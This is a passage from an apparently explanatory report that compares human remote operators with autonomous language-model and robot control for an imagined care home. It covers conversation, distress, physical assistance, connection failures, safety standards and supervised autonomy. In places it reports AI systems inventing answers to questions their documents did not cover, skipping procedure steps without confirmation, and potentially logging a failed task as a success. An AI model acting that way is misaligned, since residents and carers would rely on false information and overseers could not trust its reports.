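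The language model had no visual input, so the comparison cannot show whether it failed because of poor spatial reasoning or because it could not see. A robot that can't see which chair a resident means will fail to find it however well it reasons. The model's advantage in broad information may also matter less in a care home than elsewhere. A resident asking about her daughter's visit needs one local fact, which software cannot supply without access to the visitors' book, however much information it has about geography.

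In a 2025 experiment, Hriscu and colleagues asked 34 people aged 18 to 64 to question a robot concierge about a university building and decide whether to hand it a package. Half dealt with a human operator and half with a language model. Both used the same synthetic voice and the same document about the building. After each interaction, participants guessed who was in control, and they were right in 71 of 136 cases, no better than chance. They mostly guessed "AI", including in 50 of the 68 interactions with a human, so the result doesn't show that the software seemed convincingly human. An operator who typed short factual answers through a synthetic voice may have seemed like a machine.

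The experiment also made the software wait as long as a typist would, which hid its possible advantage in speed. Participants with either kind of operator often complained that replies were too slow. The language model made no mistakes about information in the document, but eight times it answered a question that the document did not cover instead of replying that it had no answer. If the software in the care home invented an answer such as "yes, she's coming at three", a resident could be left waiting all afternoon.

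Missing information about the situation can be a problem even when software has all the relevant general knowledge. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, studied 73 patients with a mean age of 72.5 who were having surgery for skin cancer. The patients practised a 14-step wound-dressing procedure with a smartwatch voice assistant operated by a medically trained researcher. The assistant was not a robot, but a resident might ask a robot similar questions. Of the 160 questions that needed an answer, 67 (41.9%) depended on what was happening at the time, such as "Is this the tape?"

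The researchers then put the patients' questions to seven language models, none of which could see the patient. On average, the models gave faulty answers to 68% of the questions. When the researchers supplied the full procedure and a clinical leaflet, the average fell to 55%, and the best model still failed on 39%. Given the full procedure, six of the seven also became more likely to move on to a later step without confirmation that the patient had finished the current one. Explicit instructions to avoid such errors reduced but did not eliminate them. Another language model did most of the marking, and people checked a sample, so the rates are approximate. The models also answered one question at a time from a transcript. In a live conversation, good software could get the information it lacks by asking the patient to read out the label, and the home should check whether a product does this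 or guesses.

Giving an autonomous system some visual information may not be enough to close the gap with human operators. In *A Comparative Study of Human-operated and AI-driven Guidance*, Guo, Mochizuki and colleagues (2025) had a wheeled robot give five-minute tours of three kinds of pufferfish at an aquarium in Osaka. In 212 tours, an operator spoke through the robot, and software converted their voice to the robot's tone. In 65 others, the language model GPT-4o composed the speech while an operator drove the robot. Visitors wore head-mounted cameras, and the model received a one-sentence description of what they seemed to be looking at.

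Visitors' ratings averaged 6.0 out of 7 for operators and 5.4 for the language model. Operators scored significantly higher on nine of the 11 questions, including closeness and whether speech suited the situation. The exceptions were how actively visitors took part and how interested they became in the fish. Operators often said things like "follow me", while the model kept inviting questions. The model's utterances averaged 8.8 seconds, about twice the operators' 4.5. The researchers identified expressions of empathy as the main difference between the two kinds of tour.

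The language model had some help that it would not have alone. An operator could pause it and correct false information, and the team used it only when the aquarium was quiet enough for speech recognition, which would be harder in a lounge with the television on. But the model's one-sentence description contained much less than an operator sees, and newer models that process live sound and video could narrow the difference. The home would have to test them with its own residents, who are more likely than aquarium visitors to need a robot to notice when they are confused.

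### How the controls change the operator

The same operator can converse well or badly depending on the equipment, but all these comparisons treat "an operator" as a fixed standard. Miniota and colleagues tested the effect of equipment with Furhat, a robotic head with a face projected onto a mask. Five operators with performing arts experience practiced for an hour each, then held 75 five-minute conversations about ethical dilemmas with 25 people. Each participant talked to the robot three times, and the operator used different controls each time.

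| | Screen with transcript | Screen with live sound | Virtual-reality headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator received | Fixed video and an automatic transcript | Fixed video and the person's voice | Immersive video and the person's voice |
| How the operator replied | Mostly prepared lines and gestures | Mostly prepared lines and gestures | Their own voice, gaze and expressions |
| Average gap before the robot spoke | 6.70 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 2.27 seconds |
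| Chance that the robot interrupted at a change of speaker | 17.8% | About 14% | About 6% |
| How long the person spoke | 93 seconds | 106 seconds | 123 seconds |

Live sound alone cut the average gap by four seconds, even though the operators still had to choose from prepared lines. With only a transcript, operators could not easily tell when someone had finished, and some felt rude interrupting. The headset did not significantly shorten the gap further, but people rated the robot more highly with it and felt that they and the robot understood each other's emotions better. This may be partly due to the operator's natural voice, which only the headset condition used.

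Even a delay of 2.27 seconds is more than ten times the gap in everyday conversation. However, participants took between 1.7 and 2.0 seconds to answer the robot, perhaps because ethical dilemmas require thought or because they had adapted to its pace. A two-second delay may therefore be acceptable in a slow, reflective conversation but could irritate people in a quick exchange about tea.

If the home compares software with an operator who works from a transcript, the software may do better because the transcript limits the operator. The controls that work best for the person talking to the robot may also be the hardest on the operator. The operators rated the headset as the most demanding option, and one reported feeling more responsible when using it. Another felt more comfortable when they couldn't hear the other person. Not hearing distressed residents might protect an operator over a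 whole shift, but it would also remove much of what the operator needs to recognise distress.

### Recognising distress, and helping

Conversations about holidays, food, pufferfish and ethical puzzles reveal little about how an operator or software would respond to a resident who says she doesn't want to wake up tomorrow. She may be tired of being in pain, grieving, or thinking of suicide, and her words alone don't show which. Her tone, her face and what happened that morning would all help, but an operator or language model reading only a transcript has none of this information. Software can analyse a voice directly, but it doesn't necessarily use the voice to judge mood. ERICA's software, for example, measured pitch and loudness to time its murmurs, but used word lists to judge whether someone was happy or upset.

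Distress that a person hides is even harder to recognise. Chiang and colleagues cite work by Tak and Gratch in which GPT-4's judgements of people's emotions were closer to those of outside observers than to what the people themselves reported. Such a model could miss distress in residents who hide it from visitors. A remote operator who has never met the resident is also an outside observer and may do no better. A carer who knows that the resident always jokes when she is frightened has an advantage over both the model and the operator.

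A similar problem arises when a resident with dementia asks when her husband, who died years ago, will be home. A prompt and accurate answer could be cruel. Neither an operator nor a language model can choose a kind reply without knowing that he died and how she usually reacts to being told. The care home can give this information to either of them, so a fair test would give it to both.

Chiang and colleagues compared what a robot and human therapists say when giving emotional support. They used 3,512 written exchanges between licensed therapists and people seeking advice online, and 560 replies that a robot running GPT-3.5 gave to 21 university students over five sessions. Software converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that texts about similar things had similar numbers. About 91% of what the students disclosed fitted topics that people had also raised with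 therapists. On these topics, the robot's replies were close in meaning to the therapists'.

This similarity does not show that the robot helped anyone. The advice "talk to someone you trust about this" is common in therapy and suits many problems, but it could endanger the resident who says that the night carer twists her arm, if he is the person she would turn to. The comparison also used written advice as its human standard, so it could not capture a therapist's silence, tone or decision to call for help. The students were younger than the people writing to therapists and were not selected for being in crisis. Chiang and colleagues analysed existing records partly because they considered a high-risk study with users premature.

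Chiang and colleagues cite other studies that reported less loneliness, stress and anxiety after programmes of support from social robots. These outcomes are better measures of benefit than wording, although the studies do not establish whether software helps as much as an operator would. A trial in the care home could ask residents whether they felt understood and check whether they were calmer an hour later. It should also record how often somebody needed urgent help, how often the operator or software recognised this, and how long a trained person took to reach the resident.

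## Comparing operators and autonomous systems in movement and touch

The advantage that operators have in conversation may not carry over to movement. A robot can often correct a clumsy reply in its next sentence, but if it pulls on a resident's arms a moment too long while she gets out of her chair, she may fall before anyone can intervene. Physical help also depends on forces, which a camera and a microphone do not convey.

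### How helping someone stand can go wrong

Suppose the robot in the invented care home stands in front of a resident, offers her its forearms to hold, and draws back slowly as she rises.

Under remote operation, the cameras in the robot's head may show her shoulders but not her feet as the robot leans in, so the operator could miss a slipper that has caught under the chair. A carer holding her arms would feel the resistance, but an operator may feel nothing, or only a substitute for the real force. Darvish and colleagues point out that some systems give the operator a physical cue with no direct relation to the force at the robot's hand. For example, a buzz in a glove might show that she is holding on but not that her weight is shifting to the left.

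Delay makes this worse. Suppose the picture takes 0.15 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes 0.25 seconds to react, and the command takes 0.15 seconds to return. With these invented figures, a robot arm moving at 20 centimetres a second travels another 11 centimetres between her first wobble and the start of any correction. If the connection fails, a badly designed robot could keep carrying out its last command. Even on a perfect connection, the operator can misjudge depth on a flat screen, or turn to answer a colleague and move the robot's arms along with their own. Tiredness makes such mistakes more likely, so staffing matters as well as equipment.

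An autonomous robot can fail at the same task without any network trouble. Its software might mistake a blanket for the resident's lap and put an arm in the wrong place. She might have a new walking frame or a catheter tube unlike anything in the training data. The software could also pursue the wrong goal. "I can't sit here any longer" may be a request to stand or a complaint about the cushion, and a system designed to get her upright may keep pulling after she has changed her mind. It may also not detect that it has failed. If it counts a stand as complete when her shoulders reach a certain height, it could record a success while she is hanging from the robot's arms.

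Software on the robot can respond to a change in force within milliseconds because no signal has to cross a network, but the response may be wrong. A remote operator is more likely to realise that, for example, a slipper has caught, but perhaps half a second too late.

### Small errors in long tasks

Fetching a cup of tea could easily take 20 steps, from finding the cup to letting go of it at the right moment. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the robot completes the errand about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), whether an operator or an autonomous system controls it. Raising that to 99% would require each step to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

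Retrying helps a lot when a failed step does no harm. If the robot notices every failure and tries once more with the same odds of success, only one step in 10,000 fails and the errand succeeds about 99.8% of the time. Retrying works when a napkin slips out of the robot's hand, but it cannot undo a fall.

Real failures also tend to cluster, since dim light or an unusual cup can make several steps fail at once. Clustering raises the average success rate above 82%, but the same few residents may then experience most of the failures.

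### What autonomous robots can do in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure, a Californian robotics company, published a test of Helix 2.5, the software that controls its humanoid robot, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no data. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the robot completed 237 of 420 trials (56%) and that the scoring was blind. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the tasks.

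| Task | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Folding towels | The four corners of each towel within about an inch of one another | Three minutes per towel |
| Making a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

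Figure set these rules in advance and gave no credit for a partly finished task. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial counted as a failure. The company had trained the robot on the three tasks in other places, with other toys, towels and bedding, and did not adjust the software between homes.

Strict scoring makes 56% look worse than the robot's handling of individual objects may have been. A robot that dealt with each of 14 toys correctly 96% of the time would finish only about 56% of rooms, if its errors were independent. (This is an illustration, because Figure's 56% covers all three tasks.)

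Figure also tested an otherwise identical model that lacked Helix 2.5's general training on a large collection of human behaviour. It succeeded in only 9% of trials, so the general training probably accounts for most of the improvement. Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, describes the collection as video of everyday activities that people record with a phone app and wearable cameras. Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses, which may matter much more for helping someone out of a chair than for handling towels.

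These are all company figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has peer-reviewed them. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, said the company had rented the homes, so the robot was probably not working around the people who usually lived there. The 183 failures could include anything from a wrinkled duvet to a person stepping in to prevent an injury. A care home would need to know how many were dangerous, because frequent harmless failures may be more acceptable than rare ones that hurt someone.

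*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February 2026 report for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that developers rarely showed robots coping with new places and objects, and advised readers not to assume this ability without a demonstration. Rivière and Denain judged laundry folding and tidying to be the household tasks closest to real use. Roboticists told them that some warehouse robots, by contrast, pick or unload items with over 99% reliability, but a warehouse's space can be arranged around the machine. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for example, works in an area without people and calls for human help with items it cannot handle.

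A second recent system relies less on training for particular tasks. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project from Stanford and Caltech, connected a general vision-language model, GPT Astra, to a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid. The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen and recorded it with cameras and a laser scanner. The model turned the recordings into a virtual copy of the room, then carried out requests by choosing from ready-made skills, including walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. It received feedback after each action, so it could try again or change its plan.

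In one demonstration, someone asked the robot to fetch medicine they had forgotten. The medicine was out of sight, but the robot used stored images to find the right drawer, opened it by hooking the handle and walking backwards, and handed the medicine over. A care home might want a robot to do a similar errand. However, the robot is slow, since the video of it taking an object out of a drawer plays at up to 14 times normal speed. The demonstrations took place in one kitchen, so they cannot show how often the system would succeed in others.

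A care home would also have many residents' medicines, so a request for "my medicine" could send the robot to the wrong box. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* claims that the company's previous software could pick out individual pills using touch sensors and cameras in the palms, but even a robot that did this perfectly could deliver the wrong pill.

A robot's success at household chores is weak evidence that it can give care, because a person, unlike a towel, may flinch, lean on the robot, change their mind or bruise if it grips too hard. A 2025 review of 41 studies of care robots reported benefits for depression and quality of life, but Market Business News points out that the studies covered various kinds of robot and do not establish that the humanoids now on sale for homes can give personal care safely. Even in a factory, where the people nearby are trained workers, BMW added safety barriers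 and partitions for its trial of an earlier Figure robot.

### What operators have done with humanoids

Research on medical uses of humanoids has relied more on operators. *Humanoids in Hospitals* (2025) describes a system for remotely controlling both arms of a Unitree G1. The system tracked the operator's movements and used an impedance controller, software that makes an arm give way somewhat like a spring when it meets resistance. Operators used it for seven procedures, including physical examinations, emergency treatment and work with needles. The paper reports promising measurements for ventilation, in which the robot squeezes a bag to push air into the lungs, and for ultrasound-guided tasks.

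*Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (2026) reports that these experiments used mannequins, and it went further by testing a robot on a cadaver. An operator used a G1 to hold and move an endoscope, a thin camera, inside the cadaver's nose while a surgeon opened one of the sinuses. The robot kept the surgeon's view clear throughout the operation. This shows that an operator can guide a humanoid accurately in a narrow space, but neither a mannequin nor a cadaver can pull away or faint as a living patient might. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) concludes that surgery requires stability, precision and safety assurance that no humanoid had yet demonstrated in a clinical setting.

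HomeBody and the hospital researchers used the same model of robot for different tasks, so their results cannot show whether an operator or software controls it better. A fair comparison would test both on the same task.

Surgery with other kinds of robot is one fairly close comparison. *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (Shademan, Decker and colleagues, 2016) compared a robot that stitched pig intestine by itself, under supervision, with surgeons, some of whom operated through a remotely controlled surgical robot. The autonomous system did better overall on measures such as how evenly the stitches were spaced and how much pressure the join withstood before leaking. However, it used different equipment from the surgeons, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy. Stitching an anaesthetised patient also rewards steady repetition, while a resident getting out of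 a chair moves differently each time.

To compare operators with software, the home would need a trial in which both used the same robot to help the same group of residents stand. None of the household or medical studies described here tested this. A supplier who claims that either form of control is safer for the task should be able to cite such a trial, or at least one with healthy volunteers in harnesses.

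### Touch that is meant to comfort

Sometimes touch is the purpose of an act, as when a carer holds a frightened resident's hand. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* (Howcroft, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed robots that combine language with touch intended to affect how people feel, and found only 11 systems. Operators controlled four directly and triggered prepared movements in another five. The other two were autonomous, but one of them, a soft robot shaped like an octopus, had not been tested with users. Eight of the 11 had no touch sensors, so they could not have sensed a person pulling away.

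The review compares touch with speech, or one kind of touch with another, but never an operator with software. Even the systems under direct control provide little evidence about an operator's skill. In two Dutch experiments, for instance, a small humanoid called NAO put its hand on people's shoulders while they watched frightening films. An operator controlled the robot, but it spoke scripted phrases at moments the researchers had chosen beforehand.

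In the first of those experiments, with 39 adults, the touch had no significant benefit for stress, emotion or impressions of the robot. In the second, with 67 adults, it lowered heart rate and increased feelings of intimacy. Howcroft and colleagues suggest that familiarity may explain the difference, because everyone in the second experiment had seen how the robot looked and moved before the film began. A care home could easily let residents watch the robot for a while before it touches anyone.

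The autonomous robot HuggieBot could detect whether someone was holding, rubbing, patting or squeezing it, and respond with a movement of its own. The 48 people who tested it liked quick responses and gentle squeezes, and disliked slow arms and awkwardly placed hands. An operator working with a half-second delay would struggle to return a squeeze that quickly. Software on the robot is therefore probably better at responding to touch during a hug, although a person may be better at deciding whether a hug is welcome.

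Comforting touch can also lead people to reveal more about themselves, as 30 participants did in an experiment at a Chinese university when a counselling robot put its hand on theirs. A resident might therefore be more likely to disclose abuse or despair while a robot holds her hand. Across the review, warm, soft and natural touch tended to work better than cold, rigid touch. Most of the evidence comes from short laboratory sessions, often with students, so it may not apply to frail people who meet the robot every day.

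What a robot says about a touch can affect how people respond to it, even if the movement stays the same. In *Touched by a Robot* (2011), Chen, King and colleagues had Cody, a robotic nurse, autonomously touch and wipe the forearms of 56 people. Cody told some of them that it was cleaning their skin and others that it was comforting them. Most people responded fairly well either way, but those told that it was cleaning responded significantly more favourably.

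The participants also tended to respond better when Cody gave no spoken warning before the touch, though this result was inconclusive. It would not justify touching residents without warning, because they cannot refuse a touch they do not expect. The home could test different wordings of the warning instead. No operator took part in the experiment, so it did not test whether people would accept comfort more readily if they knew a person was moving the arm. A resident might feel differently if the operator were her daughter rather than a contractor she has never met.

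### When the connection drops

A supplier might promise a connection that is available 99.9% of the time, which still allows 36 seconds without a link in a ten-hour day. Losing the link does no harm while the robot is at its charger, but it could be dangerous while the robot is helping a resident who has left her chair and cannot yet support her own weight.

How the lost connection time is distributed also matters. Suppose one robot helps with 20 stands a day, each lasting 30 seconds (these numbers are also invented). A single 36-second outage at a random time would overlap with a stand on about 4% of days. If the connection instead dropped for one second 36 separate times, at least one drop would overlap with a stand on about 46% of days, even though average availability is 99.9% in both cases. The long outage would affect stands less often but could last for a whole stand, while the short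 drops are harmless only if the robot can support the resident by itself for a second.

Real outages also follow patterns. A wireless signal may fade in the same tiled bathroom every time, and the network may be busiest in the morning, when most residents need help getting up. The home should therefore ask for the number of gaps and the length of the longest one as well as the average, and test the connection in each room at the times when people will use the robot. The robot can also check its link before helping someone stand and not start if the signal is poor, but this does not help if the link fails halfway through.

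Like a remotely operated robot, an autonomous one can lose its connection if it relies on a model in a distant data centre. Autonomy removes this problem only if the necessary software runs on the robot.

### Why switching off is not a safe state

If a connection fails or a robot detects a fault, the robot needs to enter a safe state, meaning one that endangers nobody nearby. This can be simple for an industrial arm bolted to the floor, because brakes can hold its joints still when the power goes off. A two-legged robot falls without power, because its motors must keep correcting its balance.

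A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Treat the robot as a rigid body that pivots at the ankles, with its weight concentrated at a height L of 0.9 metres. Once the motors go limp, a small initial lean θ₀ grows approximately as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(L/g) ≈ 0.30 seconds

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A lean of one degree becomes a lean of 20 degrees in about 1.1 seconds. A real robot also has knees and hips that can give way, so it would fall differently, but an operator would still have little time to do anything useful. Locking the joints is not a reliable solution. A locked robot stays up only while its centre of mass is over its feet, and a resident pulling on its arms could easily topple it.

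A safer response is to stop the task but keep the balance system running. The robot can stand still, or bend its knees and lower itself in a controlled way. This requires power and balance software that still work after the fault, so a sensible design would keep both separate from the network connection and the task-planning software. If the battery is failing, the robot needs enough reserve energy to lower itself safely.

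CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that Tau Robotics rents out humanoid cleaning robots supervised by remote technicians, who can put a robot into a "safety mode" in which it lies down on the floor. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look, can fall over, and may thrash about and hit someone as they try to get up. Lying down may therefore be safe in an empty kitchen but dangerous in a crowded lounge, and it would be especially dangerous if a resident were holding on to the robot's arms.

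If a remotely operated robot loses its connection while it is helping someone stand up, the safest response may be to keep supporting the person, help them back into the chair, and let go only when the chair is holding their weight. The robot would have to do this by itself, so remote operation doesn't remove the need for reliable autonomous behaviour. Whether the robot should open its hands also depends on the task. Opening them could free a trapped wrist, but it could also drop a cup of hot tea on someone's lap.

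The care home could avoid part of the problem by choosing a robot with a humanlike upper body on a wide, heavy wheeled base. It can stay upright without power, although its arms still need a safe way to stop. Two legs would justify their extra risk only if they offered a benefit such as climbing stairs, which a home with lifts and level floors may not need.

### What the safety standards require

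ISO 13482, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, applies to personal care robots that are not medical devices. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. Manufacturers must identify hazards, estimate the risk from each one and reduce it, first through design, then through protective measures, and finally through instructions and warnings. The hazards include instability, harmful contact and incorrect autonomous decisions. If the control system performs a safety function, such as limiting speed or force or stopping the robot, the manufacturer must show that the function is reliable enough for the risk.

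ISO has been working on a revision that would cover service robots more broadly, so the home should ask which edition a supplier's certificate refers to. It should also ask which uses the certificate covers, because a robot that is safe for carrying laundry past residents may not be safe for helping them stand.

A newer project, ISO 25785-1, deals mainly with balance. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots on legs or wheels that must keep correcting themselves to stay upright. It was still a working draft in 2025 and could change considerably before publication, so a supplier who claims to follow it should say which version it used. Its industrial scope is also a limit, because a factory can train its workers and keep them away from a robot that might fall, and neither is realistic for residents who need the robot's help to get up.

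The home can ask for a practical test whether or not these standards are legally binding. The supplier could attach a jointed dummy weighing as much as a resident to the robot's arms, have the robot begin raising it to a standing position, and cut the network connection halfway up. The supplier could then repeat the test with a blocked camera, a failed robot joint and a nearly empty battery.

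## Dividing control between the operator and the robot

A remotely operated robot that keeps supporting a resident after its connection fails already shares control with its operator. The several ways to share control differ in how long the resident waits and which mistakes someone can still stop.

Suppose that at nine o'clock the robot in the invented care home reminds a resident to take her morning tablets, and she answers, "I've had those." She is thinking of yesterday's tablets. Today's are still in the box beside her, and the medication record shows no dose. The table shows what happens after her answer under five ways of dividing control between the operator and the robot.

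| Arrangement | What happens after she answers | Delay | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous remote operation | The operator moves the camera to look in the box, then asks her to check it | Network and thinking time on every reply and movement | Anything the operator perceives and recognises as wrong | The operator's own slips, such as opening another resident's record |
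| Operator sets the goal, software moves | The operator selects "show me the pill box", and software moves the robot and its camera | Once per goal | Wrong goals (by the operator) and small errors of movement (by the software) | A bad way of reaching a good goal, such as leaning across her face |
| Software proposes, operator approves | Software proposes "Good, I'll make a note of that", and the operator rejects it | Network, reading and decision time before every action | Bad proposals, before they reach her | Proposals that look right but rest on a mishearing, and good actions that the software never proposes |
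| Software acts, operator can interrupt | Software says the same sentence and records a dose, and the operator breaks in to correct it | None unless the operator interrupts | Errors that develop slowly or that someone can undo | Errors that do harm before the operator reacts |
| Software acts and sends help requests | Software compares her answer with the record and asks the operator about the mismatch | None for routine replies, but a long one for each request | Errors that the software recognises as possible | Errors that the software makes confidently |

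Even an operator who approves every action can judge only what the screen shows. If the software transcribes a patient's "I haven't had those" as "I've had those" and displays only the transcript, its proposal to record a dose will look sensible. An operator who also hears the patient's voice might notice the error. It is harder to notice when the software fails to propose a needed action. If the patient sounds unusually drowsy, the right action may be to fetch a nurse, but an operator busy judging one suggested sentence after another could easily not think of it.

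Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator who can interrupt the robot takes four seconds to notice a problem, one second to decide what to do and 0.3 seconds to get a command to the robot. The operator would be too late to stop a cruel remark, but might stop the resident from swallowing a second dose, and could correct a false entry in the medication record long before the next carer reads it.

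A help request causes a different kind of delay, because an operator who hasn't followed the visit has to find out why the resident is annoyed, perhaps while she repeats herself. The software could shorten this delay by sending the last minute of sound and the reason for its request along with the live picture.

### Supervised autonomy in autism therapy

Some of the most detailed evidence on supervised autonomy comes from therapy for autistic children. The DREAM Project, funded by the European Commission, developed robots that could act by themselves for limited periods while a psychotherapist supervised. Its main robot was the small humanoid NAO. In the sessions, children practised imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (looking at what someone else is looking at).

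A child sat opposite NAO at a table fitted with three colour cameras and two depth sensors. Software used the images to estimate where the child was looking and to recognise actions such as waving or covering the eyes. It could track a toy even when a hand hid it, and it could distinguish the child's voice from the therapist's. Judging emotion was much harder. Software classified facial expressions correctly about 64% of the time in realistic conditions, partly because children often showed several emotions at once.

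The system then calculated the probability that the child was showing each of a set of behaviours. Therapists had labelled recordings of earlier sessions to train this part of the software. The system combined these probabilities with what had happened so far to estimate how engaged and motivated the child was and how well the task was going.

The software chose NAO's next action by following a step-by-step script that therapists had written. If the child lost interest, it paused the script and looked for a way to regain their attention. The therapist saw each proposed action on a screen and could replace it before NAO carried it out. NAO blinked, made small body movements and glanced towards sounds without waiting for approval. DREAM therefore required therapists to supervise the therapeutic decisions but left reflexes to software. A care home could divide control of a robot's conversation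 in the same way.

The project began with remote operation. Eleven children aged three to five had sessions, in random order, with a human partner and with a NAO robot that a hidden person controlled. Turn-taking improved at least as much with the robot, and joint attention was about the same with both partners for most children. Imitation did not improve with the robot, probably because most children could already do it well. By 2019 the project had also recruited 27 children for a randomised comparison of the supervised robot with human therapy, and 21 had finished. Both groups improved at imitation and turn-taking but not at joint attention, with no significant difference between the groups.

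Daniel David and colleagues published two larger randomised trials in December 2025, in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder*. In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 had 12 sessions in a clinic, according to HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026). In the second, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 had five sessions with simpler equipment meant for schools and homes. In both trials, robot-assisted therapy and standard treatment had equivalent outcomes. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) adds that children in the clinic smiled and made eye contact more with the robot, and that those in the second trial imitated a robot better than a human.

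Neither trial had a group of children who received no therapy, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come from growing older or getting used to the tasks. A human therapist supervised the robot-assisted therapy (Scimex, *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*), and the trials compared it with human therapy, so they don't show how much the supervision contributed. To measure that, David and colleagues would have needed another group whose robot ran the same script with nobody able to reject its choices.

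The children's enthusiasm may also fade. *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* (Gómez-Espinosa, Moreno and Pérez-de la Cruz, 2024) reviewed nine small studies and concluded that robots generally improve behaviour in the short term, but that longer studies are needed. In the only randomised trial among the nine, some toddlers clearly improved with a robot and others got worse.

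A care home should be careful about applying these results to its residents. DREAM's tasks were short, explicit prompts, and the software already had the expected response to each one. In the clinical experiments, an extra adult was also in the room to mediate between the child and the robot. A resident chatting about her youth follows no script, and if the supervisor is remote, there may be no one else in the room. The medicine reminder is much closer to what DREAM tested, because it has a known sequence and only a few likely answers.

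Four therapists who had used the system for an average of about six months rated its usefulness at 4.1 out of 5. They thought automatic detection of behaviour could reduce their burden, but wanted it to be more accurate. Their ratings of how easy the system was to learn ranged from 2 to 5, so a home should not assume that every carer will find the controls easy to learn.

### Learning from the supervisor's corrections

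When a therapist rejects an action and chooses another, the choice indicates what the robot should have done. Emmanuel Senft, one of DREAM's researchers, helped develop a method that uses this information during the session. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the method in two English primary schools.

Children aged eight to ten used a large touchscreen to play a game in which they had to keep ten animals alive by working out what each one ate. The NAO robot sat opposite and could encourage the child, repeat a rule, or move an animal closer to its food as a hint. The software chose among 655 actions using 210 measurements, such as the distances between animals and how long ago the robot had last acted.

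At first the software had not learned any actions, so a supervisor selected each one on a tablet. It soon began to propose actions based on her earlier choices. She could accept a proposal or cancel it, and if she did neither, the robot carried it out after a short delay. Senft and colleagues intended this rule to save her work, but it also counts silence as approval. A supervisor who looks away for a moment can let an error through, and the software may then treat that error as acceptable next time.

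Seventy-five children took part, 25 with each kind of robot. A passive robot gave only the instructions. A supervised robot learned from session to session, and an autonomous robot then used what the supervised robot had learned, without anyone correcting it. Training took a little over three hours in total.

The autonomous robot reproduced the supervisor's timing well. For example, after an animal ate, it waited about as long as she had before congratulating the child. But it did not reproduce how often she used each kind of action. In a care home, frequency could matter more than timing. If a robot reminded a resident about her tablets at sensible moments but twice as often as a nurse would, she might take them twice.

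Children with the supervised or the autonomous robot discovered more correct pairs of animals and food than those with the passive one, and results for the two active robots did not differ significantly. *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision*, Senft's thesis (2018), put the improvement in measures of play at 10% to 30%. However, the children did not learn more. On a scale that allows for how much each child already knew, the average gain was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one, differences too small to be meaningful. The software had copied a teacher whose help improved the game but not the test results. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a simple hand-written program or even random hints might have worked as well.

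The supervisor's workload did not clearly fall as the robot learned. Over the 25 supervised sessions, the numbers of proposals she accepted, proposals she rejected and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant. She said that the work became easier, and she began typing notes during sessions, so these counts probably miss some of the reduction in her workload. But her diary records that she was "auto-skipping" suggestions that were often good. Senft and colleagues attribute this to the robot proposing actions too often, which left her too little time to judge each one.

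The study's only supervisor was a psychology doctoral student who did not know its hypotheses, and someone else might have come to trust the robot sooner. Her habit still suggests a risk in relying on operator approval, because a tired operator could just as easily start accepting everything, and the log would then make it look as though the software had become very good.

### Sharing the steering

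An operator and software can also share the task of moving a robot through a crowded corridor. *Preference-Based People-Aware Navigation for Telepresence Robots* (Bacchin, Beraldo and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 45 people of a robot that had a humanlike upper body on a wheeled base. Twelve of them drove the robot and could see only its camera picture and its position on a map. The others walked towards it in a corridor or stood waiting, sometimes looking at it and sometimes talking to each other.

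Each driver used direct control and two forms of assistance. With assistance, the driver pressed keys for left and right when they wanted to change the robot's course, and software did the rest. In the version that Bacchin and colleagues designed, the software gave every spot around the robot a score between 0 and 1 for each of several considerations, including obstacles, the driver's command and where people would be in a second's time. It multiplied the scores and sent the robot towards the spot with the highest product:

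score(x) = P₁(x) × P₂(x) × … × Pₙ(x)

A spot occupied by an obstacle scored zero, so the robot could not choose it whatever the driver commanded. When people kept looking at the robot, the software treated this as a sign that they wanted to interact and raised the scores of the spots in front of them. The other form of assistance used standard software that steers around people but does not estimate who wants to talk.

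| | Direct control | Assistance that reads gaze | Standard assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations reached | 93% | 79% | 75% |
| Successful stops beside people | 100% | 63% | 26% |
| Share of the time the driver spent sending commands | 100% | 27% | 28% |

Direct control was the most accurate, but both kinds of assistance moved the robot more smoothly and kept it further from the person walking in the corridor. The robot never hit anyone in any condition. About two thirds of the drivers preferred the assistance that read gaze, even though it missed more destinations. They may have preferred it because they had to steer less.

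The stopping figures make assistance look worse than it would be in practice. Bacchin and colleagues told drivers not to use the stop command with assistance, to find out whether the software would stop by itself. A care home would have no reason to forbid the command. The figures for commands, however, can overstate the benefit of assistance. A driver who sends commands 27% of the time may still be watching the picture constantly, so the result does not show that one person could drive almost four robots.

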